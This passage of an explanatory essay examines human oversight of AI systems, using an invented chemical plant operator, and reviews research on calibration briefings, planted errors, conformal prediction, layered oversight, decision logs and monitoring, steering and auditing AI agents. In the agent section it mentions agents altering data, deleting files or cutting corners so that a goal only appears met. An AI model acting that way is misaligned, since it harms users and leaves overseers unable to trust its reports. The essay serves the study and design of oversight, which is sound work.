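The effect on the night operator would depend on whether the AI had raised an alarm. After an alarm, she should usually shut the reactor down anyway, so fear of blame would push her towards the right decision. Without an alarm, she has no recommendation to examine and can't read the several thousand sensors in time. If the plant disciplines her for missing a fault that the AI also missed, her replacement may shut down healthy reactors to be safe, and will be no better at finding the faulty one.

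## Oversight arrangements for teams that depend heavily on an AI

If a plant cannot run safely without its AI, its managers can change what the night operator sees, how often she has to decide, who else is watching and what she may do without asking, whereas threatening her will not make her better at finding faults. Researchers have proposed many changes of this kind but have tested few of them in trials.

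### Supervising from a summary

Operators who depend on an AI often see only its summary of the data. Narayanan and Feigh (2025) recreated this situation on a small scale in *Impact of Team Models in Hierarchical Human-Agent Decision-Making Teams*, where participants managed disaster relief in a storm-struck city. One AI agent advised them where to put food and another where to put a generator. Participants could see where people lived and where the power was out, but they learned about flooding and no-go areas only from a condensed map each agent prepared. They could accept or override either agent's suggestion.

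Condensed maps were wrong in six of the 12 tasks. For some participants, the two agents processed the raw data the same way, so both maps were wrong together. For others, only one agent's map was wrong at a time, and the two maps visibly differed. Within each group, Narayanan and Feigh told some participants how consistent the agents were and how this affected the maps.

Participants with this briefing made better decisions over time than those without it, and did not work more slowly or report a heavier load. They accepted more of the agents' suggestions and judged the two agents' relative competence more accurately when the agents disagreed, but they were less vigilant.

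These results support the calibration view, since people made good use of accurate information about the AI's faults. They also suggest that an outdated briefing is dangerous if it lets people watch less closely. After the vendor retrained the model in the chemical plant, an operator who had learned the old version's weaknesses would have relaxed about the vessels that the new version could no longer protect.

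The agents were wrong half the time, so the experiment cannot show how people supervise an AI that almost never fails. All participants depended on the agents to the same degree, so it also cannot show how supervision changes as dependence grows. The research questions covered performance, workload and perceptions of the agents, but not whom participants held responsible for a bad placement.

The set-up also shows a weakness in buying a second AI to check the first. Two systems that process the same readings in the same way will agree even when both are wrong. The operator would learn more from a pressure sensor that feeds neither system.

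### Four conditions for effective oversight

Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer is effective if she meets four conditions. Each is a matter of degree, and how much is enough depends on the setting.

| Condition | What it requires | The night operator |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Some action open to her would avert the harm | Yes, if she may order a shutdown herself and it works within ten minutes |
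| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and about which action would reduce it | Weak after an alarm, because her evidence comes from the AI; almost none when the AI is silent |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes keeping her attention on the task | Doubtful at three in the morning in front of a screen where nothing happens |
| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, with due regard for other interests | Probably, unless the plant rewards her mainly for output |

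Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", options that only seem to give the overseer influence, such as a stop button that does not work. A shutdown sequence that takes twelve minutes would also be a pseudo-option if the operator had only ten minutes to act.

Self-control depends heavily on the job as well as the person. One of their examples is a person who oversees a fleet of autonomous vehicles, work so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders. On their account, someone in that position is not to blame for what she misses, but the employer who designed the job may be.

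An overseer's intentions can go wrong without any bad will when their duties conflict. Sterz and colleagues describe a manager who must keep an AI-assisted hiring process fair and also invite only the best candidates to interview. These duties conflict if the only way to correct unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. The night operator has a similar conflict if the plant makes her answerable for both safety and production.

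Her worst problem is that she can't tell when something is wrong unless the AI alerts her. More authority or motivation would help her little on a night when the AI raised no alarm, because she would still have no reason to intervene.

### Dividing oversight among several people

Other people may have information that the operator lacks. In a framework from a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into three layers. In *real-time* oversight, someone corrects or halts individual outputs before they do harm. In *systemic* oversight, people look for patterns across many cases and retrain the AI or redesign the work. In *compliance* oversight, people enforce regulations and contracts.

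One worked case is an insulin pump that adjusts a diabetic patient's dose automatically, even during sleep. The patient or a parent oversees it in real time. They can compare its readings with symptoms or a finger-prick test, and can switch it off. Clinicians review the records every quarter, while the manufacturer's engineers look for recurring faults and issue software updates. A clinician with three months of data may easily see that the pump misjudges meals in a particular way, which a patient would struggle to notice.

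The division works only if the layers share information. Gaube and colleagues want overseers to be able to raise a problem with another layer and inform that layer's assessment of the risk. Before the reactor rupture, the manager knew that the AI had missed two slow pressure rises, but the operator did not. A note at the start of her shift would have given her a reason to watch those vessels.

Several overseers can also do worse than one careful person. When Gaube and colleagues applied their framework to a hiring system, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other. In a hypothetical example, a lone reviewer catches 60% of errors. Two equally careful reviewers working independently would together catch 84%, since both would miss only 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of the errors. If each relaxes and catches only 40%, still independently, the pair catches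 64%, just 4 percentage points more than the lone reviewer. If they tend to miss the same errors, the pair catches less than 64%, and possibly less than the lone reviewer.

Gaube and colleagues offer a template in which an organisation writes down who monitors what, who may halt the system, when to escalate a problem and how to record decisions. They tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. Those exercises show that the template can expose gaps on paper, but nobody compared accident rates in organisations with and without it.

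### What kind of evidence supports each arrangement

Six arrangements could improve the operator's position. Only one of them has much support from experiments with people.

| Arrangement | What it mainly improves | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer, weightier approvals | Attention | Argument, and correlations among users of coding agents |
| Judging before seeing the AI's output | Independent evidence | Laboratory trials with short tasks |
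| Planted errors | Motivation and measurement | Mathematical proof and simulated workers |
| Regular practice without the AI | Skill | Argument, and before-and-after data on loss of skill |
| Written rights to decide and stop | Causal power | Argument and worked cases |
| Logs of who knew and decided what | Other people's knowledge | Argument and worked cases |

### Fewer but weightier approvals

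An operator who has to approve 120 actions in an eight-hour shift has four minutes for each and no time for anything else. If she had to approve only the six that nobody could undo, such as venting a vessel, she could spend a quarter of an hour on each and still have most of the shift left. Paid testers of Claude Code refused fewer dangerous commands later in long sessions, which gives some reason to expect that she would review six requests better than 120. But Anthropic did not assign testers to receive more or fewer requests, so something other than the number of requests could explain the decline.

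Somebody has to choose which requests reach the operator. Sterz and colleagues describe *conformal prediction*, a method in which the AI produces a list of possible answers that contains the right one with at least a chosen probability. The system acts on the answer if the list has only one, and a person chooses if it has several. In the plant, if the AI listed both "failed sensor" and "real pressure rise" as explanations for an alarm, the alarm would go to the operator. Sterz and colleagues cite research in which people and AI together were more accurate on certain tasks when the person had to choose from the list.

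A 99% guarantee still allows up to ten lists in every 1,000 to omit the right answer. If such a list has only one item, the system acts on it without anyone checking. The 99% is also an average over all cases, so most of the failures could involve one rare and dangerous type of fault. The guarantee holds only while new cases resemble those the designers used to set it.

Fewer approvals do not necessarily make an overseer's job easier, because the remaining cases may all be hard. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), a three-month study of overseers, cites earlier findings that automation condensed and intensified overseers' workload, although people had expected it to fall.

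### Judging before seeing the AI's output

A person who sees the AI's answer before forming a view tends to notice evidence that agrees with it. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high risk score for a defendant and becomes more likely to rate the risk as high. To avoid this, the system can withhold its output until the person has recorded her own view. This is a form of cognitive forcing, which reduced over-reliance in some, but not all, of the trials described earlier.

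*Build AI Systems for Discernment, Not Approval* (Ortmann Lee, 2026), a conference talk, describes a similar result from an experiment on the Duolingo English Test, in which human reviewers amplified false signals from an AI. Duolingo then recovered more independent judgement by redesigning the reviewers' interface. A talk by the company that runs the test is weaker evidence than a published trial, but its reviewers were doing real work.

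Asking people to judge a case before they see an AI's advice risks making them reject good advice. Himmelreich (2026), in *Humans Out of the Loop*, argues that people mistake difficult cases for easy ones and therefore follow an AI's advice least when they need it most. Someone who has already committed to an answer may be even less willing to change it. An organisation that tries this arrangement should therefore count how often people reject good advice as well as how often they reject bad advice.

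The night operator cannot form a view of several thousand sensors before an alarm. The hourly gauge round that the manager cancelled was the closest the operator came to doing so. If each round took ten minutes, cancelling the rounds saved 80 minutes per eight-hour shift.

### Planted errors

Yin and colleagues proved that planted errors can keep rational workers checking an AI's work however good the AI becomes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi recommend them for supervising agents. Planted errors also let an organisation estimate how many real errors get through.

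Suppose that a bank plants 200 errors in the AI's loan assessments over several months, and a reviewer catches 120. Her detection rate is 120 / 200, or 60%. The 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) = 0.068

or about 7 percentage points, so her true rate on errors of this kind is probably between 53% and 67%. If 100 real errors pass through the same review, about 40 will survive. The margin on her detection rate alone makes that 33 to 47, and chance variation among the 100 errors widens the range further. With only 50 planted errors, the margin would have been 14 points.

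Her real detection rate may be lower, because planting makes errors more common. If one assessment in 1,000 is really wrong and the bank plants errors in 5% of them, she sees about 50 times as many errors. According to signal detection theory, she should then reject an assessment on much weaker evidence. If the bank plants errors for a test period and then stops, she will probably become less alert and catch fewer than 60%. If it keeps planting them and she cannot tell them from real errors, she will stay just as alert to the real ones. She will also reject more correct assessments, which the bank has to count.

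Planted errors may be easier to find than real ones. In the emissions-checking experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught 82% of spelling mistakes, such as confused digits, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules on what to count. If a company planted 100 errors of each kind, reviewers who caught errors at those rates would find 57% of them. If nine-tenths of the AI's real errors broke the rules and the rest were spelling mistakes, the same reviewers would find only 36%. A company should therefore copy its planted errors from mistakes the AI has made.

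To test monitoring instead of review, the plant would have to suppress an alarm and see whether the operator noticed the fault. It could do this safely only in a simulator.

### Regular practice without the AI

Operators need practice both to judge the AI's output and to take over in an outage. According to the World Economic Forum article on the oversight paradox, AI most affects expert tasks that call for judgement, and oversight depends on that same judgement. The article also reports that Anthropic declines to predict widespread loss of skill. The Polish colonoscopy study is the best sign that skills can be lost quickly, but it did not test whether practice would prevent this.

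Practising on real cases without the AI can reduce accuracy. For example, a hypothetical loan officer is right 80% of the time alone and 88% with the AI. If she handles 100 of her 2,000 cases each year without it, the bank should expect eight extra mistakes. It could avoid many of them by showing her the AI's assessment after she has recorded her own, so that she can reconsider before the decision takes effect. The main drawback would then be the extra time she spends.

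A plant can't switch off its alarms to give the operator practice, so it would have to use a simulator, with the immediate feedback recommended earlier. The drills should include an outage, in which she brings the reactor to a safe state by hand.

### Written rights to decide and stop

The invented plant can remove the responsibility-authority double bind described earlier by stating in writing that the operator may shut the reactor down without permission. It should do so because about one alarm in 21 is real and a missed fault costs 100 times as much as a needless shutdown. Ignoring an alarm therefore costs as much as 4.8 needless shutdowns on average (100 / 21), while obeying it costs slightly less than one (20 / 21). Waiting for the manager makes sense only if he has better evidence and can answer in time.

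The written rule has to treat accepting and overriding the AI's recommendation alike. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who know they must file a report after overriding a system may not override it if they think they couldn't give a good explanation. If the plant wants reasons on record, it should ask for them after both acceptances and overrides, perhaps for a random sample of each.

Stopping an agent also has to be safe. An agent stopped halfway through a plan to change a reactor's load may leave the valves in a worse position than at the start or the end. The right to stop such an agent is useful only if engineers have defined a safe state for each stage of the plan and tested that the system can reach it.

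The right to shut the system down will lead to some needless shutdowns, and if a manager complains about each one, people will soon stop using it. Gaube and colleagues list willingness to act, along with authority and skill, among the things an overseer needs to intervene.

### Logs of who knew and decided what

Ordinary system logs record the AI's output and which button the operator pressed. To learn from the rupture, investigators would also need to know which version of the model was running, what the operator's screen displayed, which faults the vendor and the manager already knew about, and whom they had told. If the logs included this information, investigators would identify the manager's involvement within a day.

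Reviewing logs can prevent harm as well as explain it. In the radiology case that Gaube and colleagues work through, senior staff examine the AI's outputs together with the radiologists' responses and can replay individual cases. According to the paper, this can fail because the logs may be incomplete and totals may hide the errors that matter most to patients.

A company can also use a decision log against its staff. Operators who expect this may write whatever is easiest to defend. The plant could reduce the problem by logging managers' decisions in the same detail, including decisions to keep a flawed model in service or cut a staff position.

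### Auditing, monitoring and steering agents

AI agents make records more necessary and harder to use, since an agent may take dozens of steps towards a single goal. Data & Society's primer on AI agents, by Samir Passi and Ranjit Singh, draws on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. Users who set a goal for an agent also give it some discretion over how to pursue that goal, and if its actions diverge from what they intended, it may alter data, delete files or waste resources. Because agents work fast and across several systems, a small mistake can spread before anyone notices it.

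According to the primer, overseeing agents requires monitoring, steering and auditing. While the agent worked to bring unit 3 to 80% load by six o'clock, the operator would monitor its steps as it took them. She would steer it by correcting the plan when she learned that a standby pump was out for repair. Afterwards, she or a colleague would audit the work to check whether the agent had met the goal or had cut a corner to make it look that way.

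That last check matters because an agent that seems to have succeeded may have lost track of key information or overlooked how one sub-task affects another, as Data & Society points out. A laboratory can often repeat an analysis that an audit finds to be wrong, but the plant cannot repeat a night's production. It would therefore need to catch more of the agent's mistakes through monitoring and steering, which are the tasks its operator has the least time for.

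Fieldwork in one laboratory can reveal what overseers have to do, but it does not measure how many of an agent's mistakes they catch.

### When to automate fully, slow down or do without the AI

All of these arrangements take time or money, and some teams would do better without them. *Humans Out of the Loop* argues against human oversight of decision-support systems. Himmelreich compares people who know that they misjudge difficulty to Odysseus, who had himself bound to the mast, and says that they should commit in advance to defer to the AI. Data & Society argues that agents, by contrast, will always need human oversight because failure is a normal part of how they work. Frequent failure shows that agents need a safeguard, but it does not show that a person can be that safeguard. An organisation can determine by measurement whether a person can.

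A reviewer improves on the AI alone if

p × q × L > (1 − p) × r × F + K

Here p is the share of the AI's outputs that are wrong, q is the share of those errors that she catches and corrects, and L is the loss from each uncorrected error. r is the share of correct outputs that she overrides, F is the loss from each such override, and K is the cost of one review.

Suppose that an AI is wrong in ten of every 1,000 cases. The reviewer catches six of the ten errors but also overrides 2% of the 990 correct outputs, or about 20. Leaving aside the cost of her time, she reduces total harm only if a missed error does more than 3.3 times as much harm as a wrong override. Errors in routine loan offers might not be that harmful. In the chemical plant, a missed error does 100 times as much harm as a wrong override, so her review prevents far more harm than it causes.

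*READY or Not* (2026) proposes that organisations measure an AI agent and its human oversight together, and report the combination's reliability, supervision burden and operating cost. These measurements would supply several of the figures in this calculation, whereas a certificate for the AI alone would supply only p.

**Automating fully** makes sense if the law permits it, the harm from a single failure is limited or reversible, and a reviewer still fails this test after the organisation has improved her job. It also requires good evidence of how the AI performs in rare conditions, which is hard to get because, as the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative observes, modern AI tools fail rarely but unpredictably. The plant, for example, did not know what its retrained model could no longer detect. Someone, most plausibly the manager who chose to automate, would still have to answer for the results.

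A team can also automate one part of a decision. The plant could shut the reactor down automatically at every AI alarm, since the operator should usually obey the alarm anyway, and still let her shut it down on her own evidence when the AI raises no alarm. This would cause some needless shutdowns that she could have prevented, but she could focus on the faults that the AI misses.

**Slowing down** is the better choice if people could catch the errors with more time and the work can wait. A software company can limit how many AI-written changes each reviewer receives. Sterz and colleagues suggest letting overseers slow a system's outputs. The reactor itself limits the night operator to ten minutes, so software cannot provide more time. The plant might run the reactor at a lower pressure, so that a slow rise would take longer to become dangerous, but it would produce less.

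**Not using the AI** is right if its uncaught errors would do more harm than working without it. The comparison has to be with what would really happen without the AI. In Matthias's example of a rural area with no senior pathologist, the alternative to the diagnostic program is a later diagnosis or none, so even a flawed program might save lives. The chemical plant can compare the AI with independent pressure trips, a second operator or a smaller plant that two people can run by hand. Before giving up those alternatives, the plant should disconnect the AI in a drill to see whether the night operator can still stop the reactor safely.
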